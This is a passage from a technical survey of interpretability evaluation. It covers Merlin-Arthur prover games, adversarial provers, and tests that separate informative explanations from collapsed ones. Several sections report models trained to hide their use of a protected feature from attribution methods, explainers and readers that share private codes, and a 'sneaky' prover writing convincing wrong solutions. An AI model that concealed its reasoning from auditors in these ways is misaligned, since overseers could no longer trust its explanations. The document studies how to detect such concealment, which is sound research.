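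Both the perfect Morgana and the assumption in step 4 are unrealistic. The full theorem replaces ε_s in the fraction with (κ/α)ε_s, where κ corrects for step 4 and α for Morgana's weakness. The guarantee shrinks quickly as κ/α grows:

| κ/α | Precision, both scores 90% | Bits | Precision, both scores 99% | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
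| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

### Fish, fruit and asymmetric feature correlation

The number κ, called the asymmetric feature correlation, is large when a set of features is spread over many inputs of one class but concentrated in a few inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures. In the first class, six pictures each contain a different fish, and the seventh contains six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures contain one fruit each, and the seventh contains all six fish.

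Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit only the two crowded ones, so completeness and soundness are both 86%. With κ = 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71 on precision. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so the true precision is 0.5 and the features carry no information. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the features would still carry no information.

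For a feature *z* from a set *F*, the relevant ratio is

$$\frac{P(z \text{ in } x \mid x \text{ in the wrong class, with some feature from } F)}{P(z \text{ in } x \mid x \text{ in the right class, with some feature from } F)}$$

For a fish, this ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. κ is the highest average of this ratio across all sets *F* and classes. Each average is over the right-class inputs that contain a feature from *F*, using the worst such feature in each input.

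The example is less damaging than it looks because the presence of a fish is good evidence for the first class, and only the identity of the particular fish is worthless as evidence. A person who saw Merlin's selection and thought "a fish" would have learned something true.

Nobody knows how to compute κ for realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the number of features in one input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image. They conjecture that a harmful set of features would be hard for Merlin to find, and point out that the strategy would also have to work on new data. *Neural Concept Verifier* suggests a much lower limit, the number of concepts selected. That seems to be a mistake, because in its game a feature is a whole selection, and there are more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts from a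 list of 10,000.

### An adversary as strong as the explainer

The number α compares how often the two provers convince Arthur. It is Morgana's success rate on wrong-class inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features, divided by Merlin's success rate on right-class inputs that contain one. Morgana only needs to be about as good as Merlin, not perfect. If α is 0.1, a measured soundness error of 1% counts as much in the bound as a 10% error would if α were 1.

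Even when both provers use the same algorithm, Morgana can fail where Merlin succeeds, because their tasks can differ in difficulty. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where every image in one class has *k* non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each of these images has a partner in the other class that contains the same *k* pixels among many others. Arthur accepts *k* pixels with the right total as proof of the first class, and any *k* + 1 non-zero pixels as proof of the second. Merlin and Arthur are always right, although the *k* pixels occur equally in both classes. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find *k* pixels with the right total among the many in a second-class image, which is the subset sum problem and has no known fast solution in general. Measured soundness would look excellent because her search had failed, just as a weight decomposition can look robust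 after too few steps of gradient ascent.

### Census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the game on census records by training a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature per person and was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and weekly working hours for women. Every record contains both features, so Arthur could infer the person's sex from which one Merlin chose.

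With Morgana in the game and soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. Nearly tripling the penalty made Merlin hide it again, but completeness fell to 45% and the discrimination no longer worked. These records left out marital status and family relationship. When the researchers restored both features, Merlin reached 71% without showing sex, mostly by showing the relationship, which indicates a person's sex. The theorem permits this, so someone still has to decide whether using that feature is acceptable.

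They also trained ordinary classifiers to hide their use of sex from six widely used attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributes to a prediction. These classifiers stayed about 98% accurate while the scores for sex were low. A classifier without the sex feature reached only 75%, so the others must have been using it.

On handwritten digits from 1 to 5, Merlin and Arthur kept their error low without Morgana, even when the selections were too small to be informative. With Morgana and soundness above 95%, the error rose for small selections, as expected if Merlin and Arthur were no longer using the selections as a code for the digit.

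The researchers then checked the bound on pairs of digits by counting how many images share a selected feature. For example, thirteen images contained one selected part of a 4, and all thirteen were 4s. The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup. It was close for larger selections and far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. These results fit the assumption that κ isn't very large and α isn't very small, but the experiment measured neither, and digits are among the easiest images to classify. In some runs, Merlin was an optimiser that used the true label to find its selection, so completeness in those runs doesn't show what accuracy to expect on unlabelled images.

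### Moving the game to concepts

The game works badly on photographs when the provers select pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* replaces the pixels with a frozen vision-language model's scores for 10,000 words and phrases, and lets each prover select 32 of them. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives results for an Arthur trained without Morgana.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | No Morgana: soundness |
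|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 10.4 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 51.8 |

Soundness means little by itself, because an Arthur that always abstained would score 100% on it. The pixel version on ImageNet is sound but right only about a third of the time. With concepts, the game lowers accuracy somewhat. The same kind of classifier reached 86.0%, 77.1% and 81.4% on the three datasets when it could use every concept score.

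Training without Morgana left completeness essentially unchanged, so the collapse in the last column can't be detected from accuracy. The collapse doesn't prove that Merlin and Arthur share a private code, because an Arthur that never saw misleading selections in training wasn't trained to abstain on them, and would probably do badly on them even if Merlin's selections were honest.

*Neural Concept Verifier* doesn't compute the information bound for any of these datasets. Precision requires a second input with exactly the same selected scores, which almost never exists when scores are continuous, and κ and α are unknown. The theory serves as motivation, and the soundness figures apply only to the particular Morgana used in training.

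### Informative about the class, in this data

The theorem relates features to the true class. It doesn't describe how Merlin selects those features or what Arthur computes from them, and it doesn't apply to an already trained model that someone wants to understand. An auditor learns what Arthur based its decision on, because Arthur receives only those features, but Merlin reads the whole input to select them.

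The guarantee also depends on the data. *Neural Concept Verifier* tests the game on artificial scenes with a shortcut, a misleading regularity that is absent from the test images. When all the training images contained the shortcut, the game didn't reliably help. On the three-class version, accuracy fell by 5.2 points once the shortcut was gone, compared with 3.7 for a similar classifier trained without the game. On the seven-class version, the game did slightly better, with a drop of 6.2 against 7.4. With 105 clean images added, about 1% of the data, the game was better on both, with drops of 2.3 against 4.3 and 3.5 against 5.5. This makes sense because Morgana can attack a shortcut only with inputs that break it.

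Codes in feature values are a more serious gap. In the bird example from the section on concept bottlenecks, the score for "wing present" was 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Merlin can show that score, and Arthur can read the species from its decimals. Morgana chooses which scores to show but can't change them, so she never has a 0.93 to show for a bird of the first species. Completeness, soundness and precision are all perfect, and the feature is informative, but a person who reads "wing present" learns nothing about why Arthur chose the species. The game removes codes that depend on which feature Merlin selects, but a concept verifier needs some other protection against leakage through feature values.

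Arthur must also have no source of information besides what the provers show. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) train language models to answer questions from retrieved documents while Merlin and Morgana mask parts of the documents. When shown misleading text, the trained models gave 25 to 60 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the original models, and 2 to 50 points fewer than models with ordinary fine-tuning. This gain in robustness is useful, but the information bound is harder to interpret because a language model also has the question and its own memory. Like a strong decoder in posterior collapse, a model that already knows the capital of France can answer correctly whatever either prover shows, so it can be complete and sound without using the document.

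Deiseroth and colleagues also propose dividing the guaranteed information by the information in the model's ordinary predictions. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a guarantee of 0.28 bits is 52% of the 0.53 bits available. This separates poor explanations from a poor model, but they evaluate only inputs that the model gets right, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

### Written solutions

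An adversary can also attack an argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and the sneaky role earned it for wrong ones that did. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all rounds so far.

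Kirchner and colleagues started from a problem much like a private code. A model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as solutions from before training, and the model was much more accurate than it was before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained on answers alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

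The relative strength of the prover and verifier mattered here too. The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier used a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover never became more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this last failure occurs because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings.

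A solution that survives this game is easy to check, but it may not show how the model found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that legibility does not take into account the prover's actual reasoning.

### What each adversary attacks

| What the adversary controls | What it can expose | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader of the unselected input | Selections that leave the evidence behind, including empty ones and most codes | Codes in which one word reverses another, full copies |
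| Which features the reader receives | Codes in the choice of features | Codes in feature values, shortcuts without exceptions, full copies |
| The ablation mask | Lookup tables and other parts that work only in certain combinations | Full copies, which an overly strict attack encourages |
| A wrong but convincing solution | Arguments that persuade without being correct | Correct solutions unrelated to the model's reasoning |

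Wäldchen and colleagues use four film reviews to show a gap in the complement adversary in the first row. Merlin includes the word "The" in a selection to tell the cooperating reader to reverse the meaning of "good" or "bad". That reader is always right, while the second reader, who sees only the leftover words, can only guess. Yet every selection fits one review of each class. Wäldchen and colleagues don't expect this to be common in practice, but it prevents a simple guarantee.

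Arthur can also be accurate with uninformative features if he sees both provers' features at the same time, as in a debate. Suppose each input is a pair of neighbouring numbers, and each number occurs once in each class. For example, (3, 4) is in one class, and (3, 2) and (5, 4) are in the other. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes that the missing one is larger. On (3, 4), Merlin shows 3. If Morgana shows 4, Arthur has the whole input, and if she shows 3 or nothing, his assumption gives the right answer. Arthur never errs, even though no single number carries any information about the class. If Arthur has to judge each selection alone, Morgana can show 4, and he wrongly concludes that the input is (5, 4).

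Attacking the shown features helps when the explainer passes on only "nice" from a mixed review, a problem the other remedies for selection left open. Suppose half of all negative reviews contain some praise. If Arthur accepts "nice" as proof of a positive review, he will be wrong on that half when Morgana shows the praise. High soundness then requires Arthur to abstain on "nice" alone, so Merlin has to show more of the review. If mixed reviews are rare, Arthur can accept "nice" with few errors, and Merlin can still give the one-sided explanation.

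Free-text descriptions of activations don't fit any of these games well. A verbalizer can write anything, so Morgana isn't confined to true statements, and a reader given only the text can't tell a false description from a true one. The verifier of Kirchner and colleagues avoids this because it receives the problem along with the solution and was trained on problems with known answers. A comparable reader for activations would have to receive the activation along with the description and be trained on descriptions already known to be true or false.

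## Tests that tell an informative explanation from a collapsed one

A training score can't show whether an explanation has collapsed, so researchers need tests that played no part in training. Most degenerate solutions pass some of these tests, so ruling them all out takes several. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because an explanation that fails them doesn't need the rest.

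### Does the explanation change with the input?

An uninformative explanation is the easiest kind to detect. For a VAE, a researcher can average the KL divergence of each latent dimension over the data and look for values near zero. But a constant code can also have a positive KL divergence, as with the encoder that returned the same shifted Gaussian for every input. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, therefore measured how much the encoder's mean for a dimension *u* varies between inputs:

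$$A_u = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(u \mid x)}[u]\big)$$

A dimension counts as an active unit if this variance is above 0.01. The constant code scores exactly 0. In the paper's models, the values fell into two widely separated groups, so the exact threshold made little difference. Removing every inactive dimension changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats.

Burda and colleagues trained a VAE on handwritten digits that used only 19 of its 50 latent dimensions. A model trained with a different objective, which averages over 50 sampled codes per input and gives a tighter bound on log *p*(*x*), used 25. They then swapped the objectives and kept training. The VAE's count rose to 22 and the other model's fell to 23, so the VAE objective itself was switching dimensions off.

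An active dimension may still carry very little information. In the linear VAE from the section on posterior collapse, *A*_u equals 1 − *s*/*v*, so a dimension can pass the threshold while carrying about 0.005 nats. The measure also misses information in the variance. If an encoder returns a mean of 0 for every input, with a small variance for some inputs and a large one for others, the code is informative but the dimension counts as inactive. Mutual information covers both cases, but researchers usually have to estimate it.

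Selections and texts have no KL term. The simplest test for these is to give the reader the explanation of a different, randomly chosen input and measure how far fidelity drops. Dingeto builds this comparison into his reconstruction score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction of the activation *h*, and the floor is the average cosine similarity between mismatched pairs. If the floor is 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of only 0.5. A constant explanation is another useful baseline, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

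A stability test can't replace these comparisons. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a single random vector, drawn once and returned for every input, meets three of the paper's reliability conditions, including the condition that a small change to the input should barely change the explanation.

Copies, private codes and lookup tables all pass this first group of tests, because they carry plenty of information.

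### Can a separate reader use it?

A researcher can look for a private code by training a second reader without the explainer's output, then comparing its fidelity on that output with that of the reader trained with the explainer. EVAL-X does this for feature selections by training on random masks. For text explanations, an ordinary language model can be the second reader.

A large drop suggests a private code. It could also mean that the second reader is worse, unless that reader still relies on the true claims, as it did in the template stories. Dingeto also trained a reader on descriptions that kept only the key words of the originals and changed the sentence patterns and the order of facts. The results differed by only about 0.05, so unfamiliar phrasing wasn't the problem.

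An explanation that copies the text passes this test, because any reader can understand a quotation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes text inversion, the usual objection that a text explanation of an activation may only be rewriting the nearby text. Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, giving it either the document or a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. A verbalizer that only repeated the text would be unlikely to produce this advantage.

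Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the information. The descriptions apparently put that information in a form that Qwen could use. The comparison works only for properties that the model under study can't already report.

A separate reader also accepts explanations that support the right answer without showing how the network reached it, such as the word "nice" from a mixed review.

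### Do the individual claims matter?

The claim-flip test changes one claim at a time and measures whether the reader's output changes. Dingeto estimates the noise with edits that should have no effect. He also checks each claim against the truth, which gives four possible results:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's output depends on it | Informative | Possible private code |
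| Reader's output doesn't depend on it | Ignored or stated elsewhere | Filler |

Without the truth check, some private codes would pass. In the three-bit example, a text explainer could write "bit 3 is 1" whenever the output is 1 and "bit 3 is 0" otherwise. Flipping this claim would change the co-trained reader's answer every time. But the claim is true only half the time, and bit 3 has no effect on the output.

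The test misses claims that the text repeats. It also measures only what the reader depends on, which may differ from what the network depends on. For example, an explanation can state a true fact that the reader needs but the network never uses. Detecting this requires changing something in the network. In a concept bottleneck, a researcher can correct a concept score and measure leakage, because the rest of the network receives only those scores.

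### Is the explanation specific to this network?

A fabricated explanation may look just as good for a different network, or for one that has learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes running at least one check with a randomised model or randomised data. The paper warns against using a method that is largely insensitive to a model's parameters to support strong claims about that model's reasoning.

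The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates, 82% of random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. If random sentences had been the only baseline, the patterns would have looked like evidence that the coordinates were meaningful. But the result for random directions shows that most directions pick out sentences with a common pattern.

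A researcher can also randomise part of the method, as Korznikov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies this check to its own use of a sparse autoencoder to detect the effect of fine-tuning on a model's activations. Measured with the autoencoder's learned directions, the effect was 15.9 standard deviations from what random variation between runs would produce, compared with 16.4 for random directions. Fine-tuning did change the activations, but the learned directions were not needed to detect the change. The check used only one set of random directions.

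The standard check for probes is a control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

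| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently from accuracy. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read.

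Critics have questioned whether a control task isolates memorisation by the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that was the most selective on other checks reached 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective by this measure. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the random labels. This objection seems fair, since a word's identity determines its random tag and language models represent word identity very well. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the network as much as the probe.

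A better control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning helps the model answer directly. States from early positions help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored on the chance that they rank a state that helps above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

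The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes a property. That is reasonable, but the network may encode the property without using it.

### Does it hold beyond the training cases?

Testing on held-out inputs exposes lookup tables if those inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way. The experiments with alignment maps showed that new sentences with familiar names can be too easy a test. Researchers should report what was new about the test inputs, such as the names, topic or length.

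The stricter version of this test also changes the parts of the network or input that are unimportant according to the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues do this to a network's weights with ablation masks. A researcher can make these changes at random or search for the worst one. A short search can miss failures that a longer one would find, so a claim that an explanation survived the search is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

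Full copies pass this test, since they leave nothing out. The test can also reject a useful explanation if the search exploits noise.

### Does it recover planted structure?

All the tests so far check for signs of a bad explanation. If researchers build the structure into a model or dataset, they know the right answer and can compare the explanation with it.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders by generating artificial activations from known directions. It pairs each learned direction *w*_j with at most one planted direction *d*_i and averages their similarity:

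$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

*L* and *N* are the numbers of learned and planted directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1. The pairing rule prevents several copies of one direction from all counting toward the score. However, a dictionary can contain the right directions but activate them at the wrong times, so the activations need a second score.

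In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten fields, using a decision tree that depends on one to four of those fields. A third of the models were also trained to give the true reason for a decision, a third to give a false reason based on irrelevant fields, and the rest weren't trained to give reasons. An agent saw a model's decisions on ten inputs and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

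When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. In the other two groups, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates internal states into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools depended mostly on the field being examined and its contents, and much less on whether that field affected the decision.

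They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. If *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the decision beyond what the agent already has, the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2}$$

A tool that only repeats the agent's own evidence has *I* = 0 and can't help the agent. This makes the benchmark a good check for copying, as long as the comparison agent gets the same ten examples.

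Planted secrets test text explanations in a similar way. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers weren't trained on these fine-tuned models, yet their explanations included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied it from the text, though they might have inferred it from the hints.

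A researcher can sometimes find the cause of a decision without retraining the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and ran the model again to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine from the verbalizer's text whether it had. Their verbalizers stopped improving on this test after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

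The main doubt about planted structure is whether it resembles structure that develops naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three habits in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the habit appeared about equally often with each method.

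Interpretability tools still found the habit much more easily after some training methods than others, and the ranking of the methods changed from one habit to another. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake habit. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

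### The three-bit explanations scored

The model in the three-bit example outputs b1 XOR b2 and ignores b3. The table applies the tests to its five explanations.

| Test | Nothing | Full copy | Honest (bits 1 and 2) | Private code | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the input | 0 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Accuracy of a separate reader | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
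| Shown bits that matter when flipped | None shown | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | None shown |
| Accuracy after retraining on shuffled labels | 50% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unseen inputs | 50% | 50–100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Output unchanged under the worst hidden bits | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F1 against the planted rule | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Measuring the amount of information can't distinguish the honest explanation from the private code, because both carry two bits about the input and one bit about the output. The honest explanation shows two independent fair bits. The code shows bit 1 if the output is 0 and bit 2 if it is 1, so the position carries one bit, and the value at that position is another fair bit. A separate reader's accuracy does distinguish them, since the reader is right 100% of the time with the honest explanation and 50% with the code.

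The control task shuffles the eight outputs among the eight inputs and retrains the explainer and reader. The copy, the code and the stored table reach 100% with any labels. An explainer that must show the same two bits for every input averages 79% when it uses the best pair. The honest explanation therefore has a selectivity of 21 points, and all the others have zero. This is the only test in the table that the full copy fails outright.

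In the test on unseen inputs, the reader trains on six of the eight inputs, including all four combinations of bits 1 and 2. The copy's result depends on whether its reader has learned the rule or memorised the examples. The code does perfectly on this test but fails when an adversary can change the hidden bits. For example, if the code shows that bit 1 is 0, changing bit 2 changes the model's output.

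The F1 score compares the bits shown for each input with the two that the rule uses. A score pooled over all inputs would be misleading. The code shows bits 1 and 2 equally often and never shows bit 3, so it would get a perfect score for identifying the relevant bits.

### Do repeated runs agree?

For most real networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers often run the same method several times from different random starting points and compare the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that dictionaries of about 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs.

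Agreement between runs depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of directions had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 directions, 87.0% when it had 4,096, and 54.5% when it had 32,768. Agreement figures are therefore hard to compare across studies.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each direction separately. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and counted a direction as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most directions reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

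Removing a set of stable directions damaged both reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable directions because they are active less often. The unstable directions mostly responded to surface features such as punctuation and word fragments.

A run may have found something even when other runs disagree with it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions from different runs span much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose one run finds four directions at right angles, and another finds four mixtures of them, also at right angles, each with weights of +½ or −½. Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every similarity between the two sets is ±0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 counts all four directions as missing.

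Agreement between repeated runs can't prove that an explanation is right, because a method that returned the same arbitrary vector every time would also produce perfect agreement. Repeated runs are most useful for showing which parts of an explanation depend on chance.

### How reliable are the scores?

The tests themselves can be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the SAEBench collection. He used planted directions for some checks so he could include a perfect dictionary in the comparison.

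Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few directions can remove a bias from a classifier. At its standard setting, this measure ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 directions deleted, its correlation with true dictionary quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved directions the autoencoders had room to learn. But it barely distinguished good dictionaries from mediocre ones. On single planted features, with 16 directions per probe, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, while their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

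Chanin also compared four versions of one design on a real language model, training each from three random starting points. On nine of the measures, a different version scored best from each starting point, so a researcher who trained each version only once would have chosen among them largely by chance.

Automated interpretability scores can depend on which text happens to be sampled, and a single run won't reveal this. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different random samples of text. For a score based on predicting how strongly a direction activates on each word, essentially none of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between directions. The ten highest-scoring directions on one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance.

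An average over many directions can be stable even if the individual scores are mostly noise. This may be why Chanin found that rescoring an autoencoder changed its average interpretability score by only about 0.5%. The average may be good enough to compare two very different autoencoders, but the individual scores are a poor way to choose directions to study or edit. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on most of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, so most of the noise came from other sources, especially the choice of example texts.

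### Tests used as training targets

A test becomes less informative once an optimiser has trained on it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers so that two attribution methods would agree about which features mattered. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for a second pair of methods, which was not used in training.

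Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the classifier to make different attribution methods agree. The training may have done this by making the classifier more linear, which could be a real improvement because linear models are easier to explain. But they acknowledge that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. Agreement between methods is normally some evidence that their attributions are correct, but after this training it is no longer independent evidence.

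Dingeto found a plainer case when he trained Pythia-160M to keep 512 chosen words easy to read from its activations. The training loss fell as low as it could, yet a newly trained probe could read none of the words. Each word was rare, so the built-in predictors had scored well by always predicting that it was absent. Giving the rare cases more weight fixed this, and new probes then ranked activations with a word above those without it 97% to 99% of the time. He discovered the problem only because he tested with probes that had not been used in training.

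Gerasimov and colleagues took a similar precaution when they used stability to build better dictionaries. They pooled directions from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. This selection guaranteed high stability, so they also compared the new dictionary with an ordinary one on SAEBench, where the new one remained competitive.
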